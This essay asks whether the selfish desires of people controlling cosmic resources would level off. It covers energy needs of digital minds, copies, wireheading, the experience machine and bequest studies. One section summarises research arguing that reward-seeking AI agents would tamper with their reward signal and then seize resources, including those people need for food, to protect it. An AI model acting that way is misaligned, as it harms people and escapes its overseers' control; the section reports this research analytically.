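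It is unclear whether anything could last that long. Experiments have shown only that protons, which make up much of ordinary matter, survive for at least about 10³⁴ years on average. If they decay soon after that, the computer would fall apart before the energy ran out.

The table shows how much power each kind of growth would need, assuming that cost rises in proportion to speed, size and number.

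| Use | Power needed | How many the Sun could power at once |
|---|---|---|
| One human-sized mind at human speed | 20 watts | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| The same mind, a million times faster | 20 million watts | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| A mind a billion times larger, at human speed | 20 billion watts | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10²⁵ copies at human speed | 2 × 10²⁶ watts | Fewer than 2 |

Running even a very fast or very large mind would take only a tiny part of one star. A person's surroundings might use more power than her mind, since she would want places to visit and people to talk to. Even if they used a million times as much power as her mind, one star could support her for about 2 × 10²⁹ years. A controller who wants one mind of roughly this kind has no use for a second star unless she values living longer than that or keeps making copies.

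More efficient hardware would get more years of life from each star. A computer must release a minimum amount of heat when it erases a bit of information, and this minimum falls with temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, it is about a hundredth of its value at room temperature. Nobody knows how close a conscious mind could come to that limit, but hardware a thousand times as efficient as the brain would give 2 × 10³⁸ years per star. A single long life would then take even less of a star's energy. But the greater efficiency would not make the desire for years level off, because two stars would still give twice as many years as one.

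At 20 watts per mind, 2 × 10²¹ stars like the Sun would support about 4 × 10⁵⁶ years of experience. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his estimate that the cosmic endowment could support at least 10⁸⁵ computer operations, or 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. If each life lasts a century, that is 10⁶⁰ years, about 2,500 times the first figure. More efficient hardware could explain the difference, though Bostrom's estimate may also differ in other assumptions.

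Signal delays would limit how large a single mind could become. The slower nerve signals take roughly ten milliseconds to cross a human brain, and light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time. A mind could therefore be almost as wide as the Moon and still send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. A signal would take about 17 minutes to cross a mind as wide as the Earth's orbit, and about 100,000 years to cross one as wide as the Milky Way.

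Speed makes this worse. If a mind thinks a million times faster than a person, what takes a person ten milliseconds takes that mind ten billionths of a second, and light travels only three metres in that time. A controller would therefore have to trade the size of her mind against its speed. If she was very patient, she might accept a huge, slow mind. Otherwise she would have to let distant parts of her mind think separately for long periods, and they would start to resemble copies more than parts of one person.

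### The dispute over unequal lifespans

In 2026, this arithmetic became part of an argument about fairness. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recommends a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people receive claims on distant galaxies and may trade them for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before advanced AI end up with permanent rights to much of the cosmos. Everyone else is still very rich by today's standards.

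One critic objected that galaxies could provide years of life as well as luxuries. The critic argued that extra mansions quickly lose their value to a person but extra years of life may not, and that the number of years available rises almost in proportion to the energy a person owns. Someone with one galaxy would then live roughly a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand, because of how people happened to divide wealth in the decade advanced AI arrived. The critic would either forbid people to sell their shares or leave most galaxies unassigned for later generations to distribute.

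Astral Codex Ten takes the opposite view in its joke about the terraformed moon. If that moon were like ours and its owner stored all the sunlight that fell on it for ten billion years, she could run a 20-watt mind for about 6 × 10²⁴ years. The owner of a galaxy with 100 billion Sun-like stars could run one for about 2 × 10⁴⁶ years. Both sides could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the moon's owner would care about the difference.

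The critic's proportion also overstates what one person could do with a thousand galaxies. The expansion of the universe is moving most of them apart, and they will eventually lose contact. Before then, an owner would have to bring their matter together, losing some of it on the way, or leave a separate version of herself in each group of galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* raises a more basic doubt about whether property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence.

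If the critic is right about what people want, selfish desires may not level off. The critic argues that the poor would lose years of life if the rich kept their galaxies. By the same reasoning, the rich would lose years by giving galaxies away, so anyone who controlled galaxies and wanted to live as long as possible would have a selfish reason to keep them.

### Is a copy's happiness one's own?

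A controller who makes a billion happy copies of herself satisfies a self-interested desire only if she regards their lives as her own. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the main argument that she could. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into two bodies, so that both people who wake up have his memories and character. They are two different people, so they cannot both be him. Yet each has the relation to him that would have counted as his survival if the other had died.

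Parfit concluded that psychological continuity matters in survival and identity itself does not. Psychological continuity is the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to her later self. On this view, a controller about to be copied has as much reason to care about each copy's future as she ordinarily has to care about her own.

That conclusion supports copying less than it seems to. A person has this reason only before she is copied. Afterwards, each copy has her own experiences, and a copy in pain gets no relief from another's bliss. Parfit thought it absurd to count surviving twice as a failure, but it does not follow that surviving a billion times is a billion times better than surviving once. Many philosophers also reject his view. Some hold that a person is a living animal. If so, no program could be her, and even moving her mind to a computer would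 only create someone similar.

Parfit also found that his view made the boundary between himself and others seem less deep, so he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. A controller persuaded by his argument might respond to the thought of copies by becoming more generous.

The copies might also compete, since each would have the controller's desires, including any desire to own galaxies, and none would have an obvious claim to be in charge. If the controller saw them as separate people, her wish to provide for them would be closer to a parent's wish to provide for children, which a later section discusses.

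Laws could also affect the number of copies. If every copy received her own vote or her own share of newly settled galaxies, controllers would have a strong reason to make as many as possible, even if they did not enjoy it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share her voting power with her copies. Applying the same rule to resources would remove that reason, because copying would divide her fortune without enlarging it.

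### Caring about distant years

People will spend resources on living very long only if they care about years in the distant future. Hall and Jones assume that people value satisfaction about 1.7% less for each year they have to wait. At that rate, an endless life is worth about as much as 59 years valued without this discount, so in their model people have little reason to pay for the ten-thousandth year.

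Someone who discounts the future by only one part in a million each year still gets 99% of the value of an endless life in the first 4.6 million years. In less than a hundred-billionth of a second, the Sun emits enough energy to run a 20-watt mind for that long.

Economists usually infer discount rates from interest rates and from choices that play out over a few decades, so these rates may not apply to people who expect to live for millennia. But Parfit's view gives some reason to expect such people to discount the distant future. A controller may have little in common with the person she becomes after a million years, and that person would remember little of her current life. She might then care about that person no more than about a stranger.

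The way she discounts future experience matters as much as the rate. If she discounts by calendar time, running faster lets her have more experience before its value fades. At 1% a year, a mind that runs a million times faster gets a million times as much discounted experience. Copies that run side by side also avoid the delay. Calendar discounting therefore removes the demand for very long lives but not for speed or copies. Speed has a technical limit, so beyond that limit she could only demand more copies, if she wants them.

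Forethought also suggests that patient people could become more important over time, because someone who doesn't discount the future saves more, so her wealth grows faster than that of someone who does. Forethought presents this mainly as a way altruists might come to own most resources, but notes that it favours patient selfish people equally. The process may be too slow to matter if people divide up the cosmos early.

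### Would an endless life become boring?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that it would in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*. The title refers to a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who took an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has already happened to her, and she has become cold and indifferent. In the end she refuses more of the elixir and dies.

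Williams thought her boredom was unavoidable. In his view, people's reasons to stay alive come from what he called categorical desires, such as a wish to finish a book or raise a child. If her character stays the same, she will eventually run out of these desires. If it changes enough to give her new ones, she has to ask why she should now hope for the life of such a different person.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. People don't want to repeat some pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to prove that they can. Others, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, can stay enjoyable as long as a person leaves enough time between them. Forgetting also helps, since a novel can feel new again after ten thousand years.

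Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to be able to make digital minds less prone to boredom, but they also warn that radical changes to a human mind could destroy personal identity or other things people value about themselves. Williams could reply that a woman who no longer gets bored by anything has escaped the problem by becoming someone else. But many people would probably accept being a little less prone to boredom without feeling that they had become someone else.

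If Williams is right, the desire for a longer life is satiated at some point, and reaching almost any such point would take little energy. A controller who grew tired of life after a billion years would have used only about 6 × 10¹⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in less than two billionths of a second. His argument does not set a similar limit on the desire for copies, because each copy could stop before becoming bored.

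### Are 2,000 years worth twice 1,000?

Forethought's example of someone who values years of bliss linearly shows only that a person could have such a preference. A gamble could test whether people actually do. Suppose a controller can either live another 1,000 years for certain or take a 51% chance of 2,000 years and a 49% chance of dying at once. If she values years linearly and cares only about her average result, she should take the gamble.

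She should also accept if someone repeats the offer after each win and doubles the prize. After twenty rounds she would have about one chance in 700,000 of living for a billion years, and would otherwise be dead. Most people would surely refuse well before then, although nobody has offered them such a choice in earnest. Their refusal would suggest that they value later centuries less than earlier ones, but it could also come from a special dread of dying today or from caution about gambles in general.

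A person could spend most of a fortune on extra years even if each added year were worth less than the last. Hall and Jones show that their main result still holds when the value of extra years diminishes sharply, so long as a given percentage increase in lifespan always raises satisfaction by the same percentage. Suppose the value of a controller's life grows with the square root of its length, so that doubling her lifespan makes her life only 41% better. If lifespan rises in proportion to spending, her desire for a longer life has η = 0.5.

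Suppose her returns from helping others are logarithmic, and she starts by giving away 90% of her wealth and spending 10% on extra years of life. After a billionfold rise in wealth, she would give away about 0.009%, because her desire for more years levels off more slowly than her altruism. If her returns from helping others were linear, she would spend no more on her own lifespan than she did at the start.

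## Could engineered contentment satisfy self-interest cheaply?

A controller who wants a longer life usually wants to spend more time feeling good. She could also try to feel better in the time she has by changing her own brain instead of her surroundings. Producing reward or pleasure directly in a mind is called wireheading, after the wires that experimenters put into animals' brains.

The argument that engineered contentment would take few resources starts from the idea that people want palaces and galaxies for the feelings they expect to get from them. Those feelings depend on what happens in the brain, and altering a brain, or a program that does the same job, takes far less matter and energy than building a palace. So if self-interest is only a matter of how one feels, a controller could be fully content with almost no resources and have no selfish use for the rest. At 20 watts each,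 the brains of ten billion contented people would use about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### Which theory of well-being?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good for the person who lives it, and hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter. If controllers are hedonists, the argument works for any fixed length and intensity of pleasure, because a blissful year inside an altered brain is as good for them as an equally blissful year among real galaxies.

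According to desire theories, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. A controller who wants to own a thousand galaxies doesn't get them by feeling as if she had them. In the standard version of these theories, a convincing delusion would be as good as the real thing only for someone who wanted nothing except certain experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a variant in which a person only has to believe that she has what she wants. In that variant, the delusion would be as good for the controller as owning the galaxies.

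Other philosophers hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. On this view, contentment alone would leave her badly off, but most of these goods still require few resources. Friendship, for example, requires another real person, but far less than a galaxy's resources. Achievement could be an exception if a controller thinks that building a civilisation across a million galaxies is a greater achievement than building one on a single planet.

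How many resources controllers spend depends on the theory of well-being they act on, whether or not it is true. If hedonism were true but a controller rejected it, she would still spend them on real galaxies.

### Wanting and liking

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed a lever hundreds of times an hour to stimulate themselves. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had one hour a day in which they could press for food or for stimulation, and some chose stimulation and starved.

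A few people with electrodes in their brains have behaved similarly. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient, known as B-19, who pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath was trying to change the man's homosexuality, and the experiment is now notorious. In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode to relieve chronic pain. She used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device away from her, then demanded it back.

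This doesn't sound like contentment. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge's explanation is that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems. He measured how much rats liked a taste by their facial expressions, because they lick their lips at sugar much as human babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly without appearing to like the food more than before. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach doubt that patients such as B-19 felt as much pleasure as their button-pressing suggested.

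An engineer who boosted wanting by mistake would produce a mind that craved more stimulation and never felt it had enough. Lasting contentment would require raising liking while leaving wanting alone or reducing it. This may be possible, because Berridge's group found small "hotspots" in the rat brain, one of them about a cubic millimetre in size, where opioid drugs increase the signs of liking.

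Another approach is to raise a person's usual mood. In a 1996 study of identical and fraternal twins, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen attributed about half of the differences in people's well-being at any one time to genes. For the stable part of well-being, which persists over the years, their estimate was around 80%. A 2015 meta-analysis by Meike Bartels found a lower average of 36% for well-being overall. These figures describe why people differ today, so they don't limit how far a new drug or gene could raise anyone's mood. But they suggest that people's baselines are partly inherited, and engineers might be able to move them.

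Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose case doctors published in 2019, shows what a shifted baseline could look like. She has a rare mutation that raises her levels of anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She feels almost no pain and scored the lowest possible on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She worked as a teacher and raised a family, with no sign of the compulsion that electrodes can cause. But hers is a single case, and she is calm rather than blissful.

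The British philosopher David Pearce has proposed raising everyone's whole range of moods, so that a bad day in the future would feel better than the best day now. People would still feel better on some days than on others, which would give them reasons to act, so they should not end up like the rat that does nothing but press its lever. Hedonic adaptation would also matter less if people adapted back to a very happy baseline. But a person who still feels somewhat better when she gets what she wants can still want a galaxy, so raising her mood would not by itself reduce her spending.

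### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they desired. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose her experiences in advance from a large library, and while inside she would not know they were artificial. Other people could plug in too, so she would not need to stay out to look after them.

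Nozick expected people to refuse. He thought we want to do things, not just experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. He thought we also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. In a 1989 version he added that this contact matters whether or not we desire it.

Several philosophers have since tested how people choose. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to first-year marketing and philosophy students. He asked others about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, had nearly all his best experiences there, and must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), American adults recruited online imagined being offered the machine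 themselves. In one version, their friends and relatives had already entered separate machines.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that their whole lives had taken place in a machine, and to decide whether to leave. He told some students nothing about their real lives, some that they were prisoners, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reused the Boris scenario but made his two possible lives equally happy. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* come from a 2020 survey of philosophers.

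| Source | Who answered | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| PhilPeople | 1,642 philosophers | Enter | 13% |
| Weijers | 140 US adults | Enter a much more enjoyable life | 42% |
| Weijers | 101 US adults | The same, with friends and family in their own machines | 68% |
| Weijers | About 80 students | A stranger should choose the more enjoyable machine | 55% |
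| Rowland | 81 online participants | A stranger should choose the machine, with both lives equally happy | 10% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in, when real life is prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in, when real life is unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in, when real life is a rich artist's | 50% |

De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People who think they live in reality want to stay there, but people are much more willing to live in a machine when they imagine they are already in one. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another reason people might refuse to plug in.

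The bias seems real but doesn't explain everything. Acceptance rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's question and the case of Boris. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for someone else, and only 12 to giving Boris a past in both worlds. De Brigard's groups were also small, and his students may have chosen to stay to keep the only relationships they knew. When Basil Smith emphasised in a similar scenario that people would have to start again in reality, 71% preferred to stay. His participants came from two countries and weren't all students.

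Rowland's result suggests that most people care about reality to some degree, since most participants chose it when doing so meant giving up no pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that they could explain their choices, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. He thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but would give up reality for enough extra pleasure.

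### Would controllers accept?

If people refuse the machine out of bias, hedonism may survive Nozick's argument, but controllers could have the same bias and refuse too. They would also gain less by plugging in than the prisoner would, because their real lives would be closer to that of the artist in Monaco. Weijers found that people who had recently felt depressed were more willing to plug in, but he tested many traits at once and had not yet corrected for that.

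Training in philosophy may not change people's answers much. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr tested whether philosophers judge these cases better than other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were only slightly more consistent, and 46% of those who chose reality had misimagined the case, for example by worrying that the machine might break. That worry is a mistake in a thought experiment, but it would be sensible for a controller offered a real machine.

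People find some kinds of engineered happiness easier to accept than others. Hindriks and Douven reported in 2018 that 29% of their participants would enter a machine but 53% would take a pill that gave them the pleasure. The pill changes how someone feels but leaves her in touch with the world. A controller could also spend an occasional weekend in a machine, which Nozick did not rule out, or raise her mood slightly and change nothing else.

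Refusing the machine doesn't mean that a controller's desires require vast resources, either. Many of the people who refused said they had responsibilities to others, and acceptance rose sharply once friends and family had gone. Real friends, work and surroundings would use a tiny part of one star's output. She would need vast resources only if she insisted on having something enormous for real, such as an empire of galaxies.

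### When more bliss is better

A controller who does accept engineered contentment may want more of it. Each year of bliss takes few resources, but someone who values every extra year, copy or increase in intensity as much as the last would always want more.

Producing pleasure with fewer resources could even lead her to spend more on herself. Suppose she values helping others and her own pleasure linearly, and with today's technology a unit of resources spent on her own pleasure is worth a hundredth as much to her as a unit spent on others, so she gives everything away. If engineers then make each unit produce a thousand times as much pleasure for her, a unit spent on herself is worth ten times as much to her as a unit spent on others, and she keeps everything. The ratio stays the same only if the technology also makes each unit produce a thousand times as much happiness for other people,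 and she cares about their happiness enough to use it that way.

A controller who loves pleasure would stop seeking more only if she wanted a fixed amount of it, or if the engineered change removed her wish for more along with her discomforts. That second kind of contentment involves more than pleasure, and she may not want it.

### Protecting the source

Someone whose machine gives her all the bliss she wants could still lose it if the power failed or an enemy destroyed the machine. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in artificial agents that try to maximize their reward over time, where reward is a number they receive at each step.

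In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave an idealised agent of this kind a "delusion box", which let it alter its own inputs, including its reward. They argued that the agent would use the box to set its reward to the maximum. Nothing in the outside world could then raise the reward further, but damage to the agent's code could end it. Under reasonable assumptions, the agent would then behave exactly as if its only task were to survive. An agent that sought knowledge instead would have no use for the box, because it would learn nothing from inputs it had invented.

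Cohen, Hutter and Osborne extended the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In their example, a box displays a number that measures how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that its reward is the number on the box or that it is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has a reason to keep the paper there forever.

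Someone could always take the slip of paper away, and the agent can always use a little more energy to make that less likely. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne therefore expect a sufficiently advanced agent to compete with people for resources, including those people need to grow food. Producing the reward takes only the slip, so the agent would use nearly all of these resources to protect it. The researchers' conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans rationally, can test its ideas without much loss and doesn't start with a strong bias toward believing that its reward is the number on the box.

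Some researchers doubt that agents would want reward in this way. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed designing agents that first build a model of the world and then judge how good the modelled world is. Such an agent would have no reason to fool its own camera, because it would know that the world had not improved. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward in training strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and need not create an agent that wants reward. He compared this with people, most of whom don't try to maximise the stimulation of their reward systems. These arguments make it less likely that an agent would seek reward, but they don't show that one that did would stop guarding it.

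A wireheaded controller is in a similar position if she cares about her future bliss. As in the earlier model of protection, her spending depends especially on whether some danger remains however much she spends, and on how much she discounts the future. But people are not ideal planners, and Routtenberg and Lindy's starving rats failed to protect even their own bodies. A controller in constant bliss might make no plans. She would probably arrange her defences before wireheading and leave an AI in charge of them, and the AI might go on gathering resources long after she had stopped caring whether it did.

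### Editing desires

A controller could also leave her feelings alone and change what she wants. If she has one galaxy and wants a thousand, she could have engineers remove the desire for the other 999. She would then have what she wants, which is what matters according to desire theories, and the other galaxies could go to other purposes.

It's less clear that the change would benefit her. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined someone offering to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every morning with a strong desire for it and always have enough to satisfy that desire at once. If each satisfied desire added to a person's well-being, the addiction would be a great benefit, which Parfit found implausible. Fitting a person's desires to whatever is cheap may benefit them no more than the addiction would.

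A controller has to choose with the desires she has now, even if she would be satisfied afterwards. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents usually have a reason to preserve their final goals, because a future self who lacks a goal will not pursue it. If she now wants a thousand galaxies for their own sake, agreeing to want only one would, by her present standards, lose her the other 999. A stronger desire gives her more reason to refuse, so the people whose spending would fall most are the least likely to accept.

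People sometimes choose to want less. Many take appetite-reducing drugs such as semaglutide because their hunger conflicts with their wish to lose weight. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. A controller might likewise be ashamed of her envy of a rival, or tired of a contest she cannot win, and be glad to lose the desire. Rivals could even agree to give up such a desire together, provided each could check that the others had done so.

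The decision, like a bargain over distant galaxies, would be easier before the wealth arrives. Because of status quo bias, she would find it easier to keep a promise never to develop a taste for owning galaxies than to give up galaxies she already had. But she can't freeze all her wants, since that would also rule out new ones she might welcome, such as a love of an art form that nobody has invented yet.

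## Does providing for descendants remove the limit?

A controller who wanted nothing more for herself might still want to provide for her children. Her children may have children of their own, so the number of people she wants to provide for could keep growing. The family's total wants might then keep rising even if each heir's wants leveled off.

### How fast a family line grows

Suppose a woman has two children, each of them has two, and so on, with 30 years between generations. Each generation is twice as large as the one before, so the tenth has 1,024 people and the thirtieth about a billion. After about 71 doublings, or 2,100 years, a single generation would outnumber the 2 × 10²¹ stars in the cosmic endowment.

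If each of her descendants has two children with someone from outside the family, the number of descendants doubles each generation, even if the human population does not grow. In a population of eight billion, the family would run out of outsiders after about 33 doublings, or 1,000 years. After that, it could double each generation only if the whole population did, which would take four children per couple.

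All 2 × 10²¹ of her descendants could share one star like the Sun, which emits enough energy to give about 3.8 × 10²² people ten kilowatts each, roughly what an average American uses today. But after another 75 doublings, at about the 4,400-year mark, the family would need the output of every star.

No real family could keep growing that fast for 4,400 years, because settlers would need far longer than that to cross our own galaxy, even at the speed of light. The calculation still shows why a wish to provide equally for every descendant has no obvious stopping point. That wish also gives a controller a reason to claim distant galaxies early, for heirs who will not exist for millions of years.

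### Concern that halves with each generation

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained that animals help their relatives because they share genes with them. A child inherits half of its mother's genes, a grandchild has about a quarter of them, and the share halves again with every generation. If a controller's concern were proportional to relatedness, she would care half as much about each grandchild as about each child.

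In a family that doubles every generation, each generation has twice as many heirs as the one before, and each heir matters half as much, so every generation matters equally in total. The 2 × 10²¹ people in the seventy-first generation would together matter no more than her two children.

The controller in the earlier example had logarithmic returns for herself and linear returns for helping others, and she kept 0.9 units of wealth no matter how rich she was. Suppose she also has logarithmic returns for each descendant, weighted by how much she cares about that descendant. The table shows how much she would set aside for 71 generations.

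| Concern for each heir, compared with the previous generation | Total for heirs, as a multiple of what she spends on herself |
|---|---|
| 40% | 4 |
| 50% (follows relatedness) | 71 |
| 60% | About 2.5 million |
| 100% | About 5 × 10²¹ |

At 50%, her heirs would receive about 64 units in total out of a fortune of a billion. At 60%, they would receive about 0.2% of the fortune, and if her concern did not fade at all, they would receive everything. The result depends on whether concern fades faster than the family grows. If each descendant had four children with outsiders, concern that followed relatedness would fade more slowly than the family grew, and each generation would matter twice as much to her in total as the one before.

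A descendant seventy-one generations away would inherit, on average, about three trillionths of one letter of the controller's DNA, so almost no descendant that distant would inherit any. Few people calculate relatedness, and adoptive parents provide for children who share none of their recent ancestry. But so distant a descendant would be a stranger in most other ways too. Concern based on acquaintance would probably fade even faster than relatedness does, since people may know their great-grandchildren but not later generations.

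A wish for the family name to last need not fade over generations, because descendants can inherit the whole name, while genetic relatedness halves each time. Cloned children or copies of a digital mind would also avoid this halving. A controller who cared about relatedness could therefore choose such heirs and care about distant descendants as much as near ones.

### Why the rich save so much

The amount people leave when they die is some evidence of how much they care about their heirs. In the life-cycle model, the standard economic model of saving, people save while they work to spend the money in old age. If they knew when they would die and had no heirs to provide for, they would die with almost nothing.

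Rich people do not behave this way. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) used American household surveys from 1983 to 1995 and found that the richest 1% held far more wealth, relative to their incomes, than the life-cycle model could explain, even when he assumed that they cared about future years as much as the present. Their wealth grew more slowly or stopped growing at around 65, but did not noticeably fall afterwards. They could have spent their savings without running out of money by buying annuities, which pay an income for life. But the richest 1% held only about 10% of their wealth in annuities or their homes, compared with about 55% for the average household over 65.

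The rich might be saving for their heirs, for medical and nursing costs late in life, or because they value having wealth. Carroll doubts that heirs are the main reason. In a 1992 survey, only 2% of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and 4% put it among their top five. In a three-hour focus group on saving, eight wealthy people never mentioned bequests as a reason to save.

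#### Parents and people without children

If heirs were the main reason people keep their wealth, those with children should keep more of it than those without. Two later studies tested this using a survey that followed Americans aged about 70 and over. *To Leave or Not to Leave* (Kopczuk and Lupton, 2007) covered about 1,575 single retirees. *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (De Nardi, French and colleagues, 2021) covered 4,634 households, including couples.

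| Source | Group | Difference between parents and childless people |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Hurd (1987), cited by Kopczuk and Lupton | Elderly Americans | Parents ran down their wealth faster |
| Carroll | Wealthy elderly people | 23% of parents had spent more than their income that year, and none of the childless had |
| Carroll, from tax data | People who died in 1982 and owed estate tax | Almost identical average wealth |
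| Kopczuk and Lupton | Single retirees | Having children only weakly predicted saving for a bequest |
| De Nardi and colleagues | Retired households | No significant difference in how fast wealth grew |

The sample of rich, elderly, childless people was small, and some of the parents' extra spending may have been gifts to their children. But the other comparisons also show little sign that parents save more.

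That does not prove that bequests are unimportant, because childless people can leave money to nieces, friends or charities. They may also need larger reserves because they use more paid care, as Lockwood (2018) notes in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*. Parents might then save for their heirs while childless people save similar amounts for nursing homes.

Kopczuk and Lupton allowed for the possibility that people without children also want to leave bequests. They compared people with similar wealth, income and life expectancy, and treated unusually low spending as a sign of a bequest motive. They estimated that about three quarters of single retirees had this motive and spent about 25% less because of it. Their method cannot distinguish a wish to leave money to someone from a wish to hold money for the status it brings.

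#### Saving for heirs or for nursing homes?

Lockwood looked at insurance as well as saving to distinguish the desire to leave bequests from the fear of late-life costs. An American retiree who fears the cost of a nursing home can buy long-term care insurance. If that fear were her only reason to save, insurance would be very attractive, because it would let her spend more of her savings on herself. Someone who wants to leave money to heirs gains less from insurance, since any savings she doesn't need for care will go to them.

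Among the single retirees in Lockwood's data, 5.6% had this insurance. A model without bequest motives predicted 15.3%, and a model with them predicted 4.3%. The model without bequest motives overestimated coverage most among the wealthiest quarter, where it predicted that half would be insured but only 12.5% were.

Lockwood also calculated what insurance would be worth to a healthy 67-year-old woman with $200,000 in savings and an income of $20,000 a year. If she valued only her own consumption but saved as much as real retirees do, she would pay up to about $97,700 for the chance to buy a policy. If she had the bequest motive that Lockwood estimated, someone would have to pay her about $7,400 to take one.

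In a model by De Nardi and colleagues, average wealth falls by 14.8% if people lose the wish to leave bequests, by 3.1% if they no longer face medical expenses, and by 42.5% if both happen. The combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops because the same savings can serve either purpose. Most households save more for medical costs, while couples and richer people save more for bequests.

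Simulations of whole economies also suggest that large fortunes depend on bequests people intend to make. In *Wealth Inequality and Intergenerational Links*, De Nardi (2002) found that voluntary bequests could explain very large estates, while money people left only because they died sooner than expected could not.

#### Valuing the wealth or the heirs

These studies treat bequests as a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger share of their money on them as they get richer. In a simple version of Lockwood's model, once people are rich enough to leave anything, they leave about 96 cents of each additional dollar. If that held at every level of wealth, a controller would spend about 4% on herself and leave nearly all the rest. Providing for descendants counts as self-interest in the sense used so far, so her self-interested share would not shrink. But the estimate comes mostly from retirees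 with a few hundred thousand dollars.

Carroll's own explanation does not involve heirs. In his model, a person gets satisfaction from both consuming and owning wealth, but the value of extra consumption falls faster than the value of extra wealth. In his example, a person with one unit of wealth or less consumes all of it. With ten units she consumes about 2.9, and with a billion she consumes about 31,600, or 0.003% of her wealth. He argues that power, prestige, pride in doing well at business, and plans for philanthropy would all lead to much the same saving. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* uses a similar model to explain why households with and without children save alike.

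Even models that include bequests often include little about the heirs' lives. Yang (2005), in *Accounting for the Heterogeneity in Retirement Wealth*, uses an "impure" bequest motive, in which parents care how much they leave but not how much their children consume. Other findings fit this motive. Carroll cites a study in which about 80% of parents with more than one child left them roughly equal amounts, although parents who wanted each dollar to do the most good would leave more to a poorer child. Kopczuk and Lupton likewise report that parents do not cut their gifts by as much as a child's rising income would warrant.

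A person who wants to leave a large estate may want it just as much with two heirs as with two million, so a growing family does not by itself make her want more. The doubling argument works only if the controller cares separately about how well each descendant lives, and the evidence that people save for that reason is weak. Her desire for a large estate could still be unlimited, however many heirs she has.

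### Trusts that never end

Some people try to provide for descendants they will never meet. One way is a trust, which holds property for people its founder chooses. For centuries, English and American law limited how long a trust could last. Under the rule against perpetuities, every interest in the property had to be certain to take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the founder created the trust. In practice, this limited most family trusts to about a century.

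In 1986 the United States strengthened its tax on wealth that skips a generation, but let each donor pass on $1 million free of it. A trust funded within that exemption avoided the tax for as long as it lasted, so a perpetual trust could benefit every later generation without ever paying it. By 2006 about twenty states had made perpetual trusts possible, mostly by abolishing the rule that limits how long a trust can last or by letting founders opt out of it.

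The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach measured the effect in a 2005 study, using reports that banks and trust companies made to federal regulators. Through 2003, a state that abolished the rule gained about $6 billion in trust assets on average, an increase of 20%. They estimated that about $100 billion had moved in total. But states that abolished the rule and taxed the income of out-of-state trusts had no visible increase. Three states had allowed perpetual trusts before the 1986 tax, and they found no sign that this had attracted money to those states.

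Tax savings therefore seem to explain most of the movement. The founders were willing to provide for descendants a thousand years away, but there is little evidence that they would have paid much to do so.

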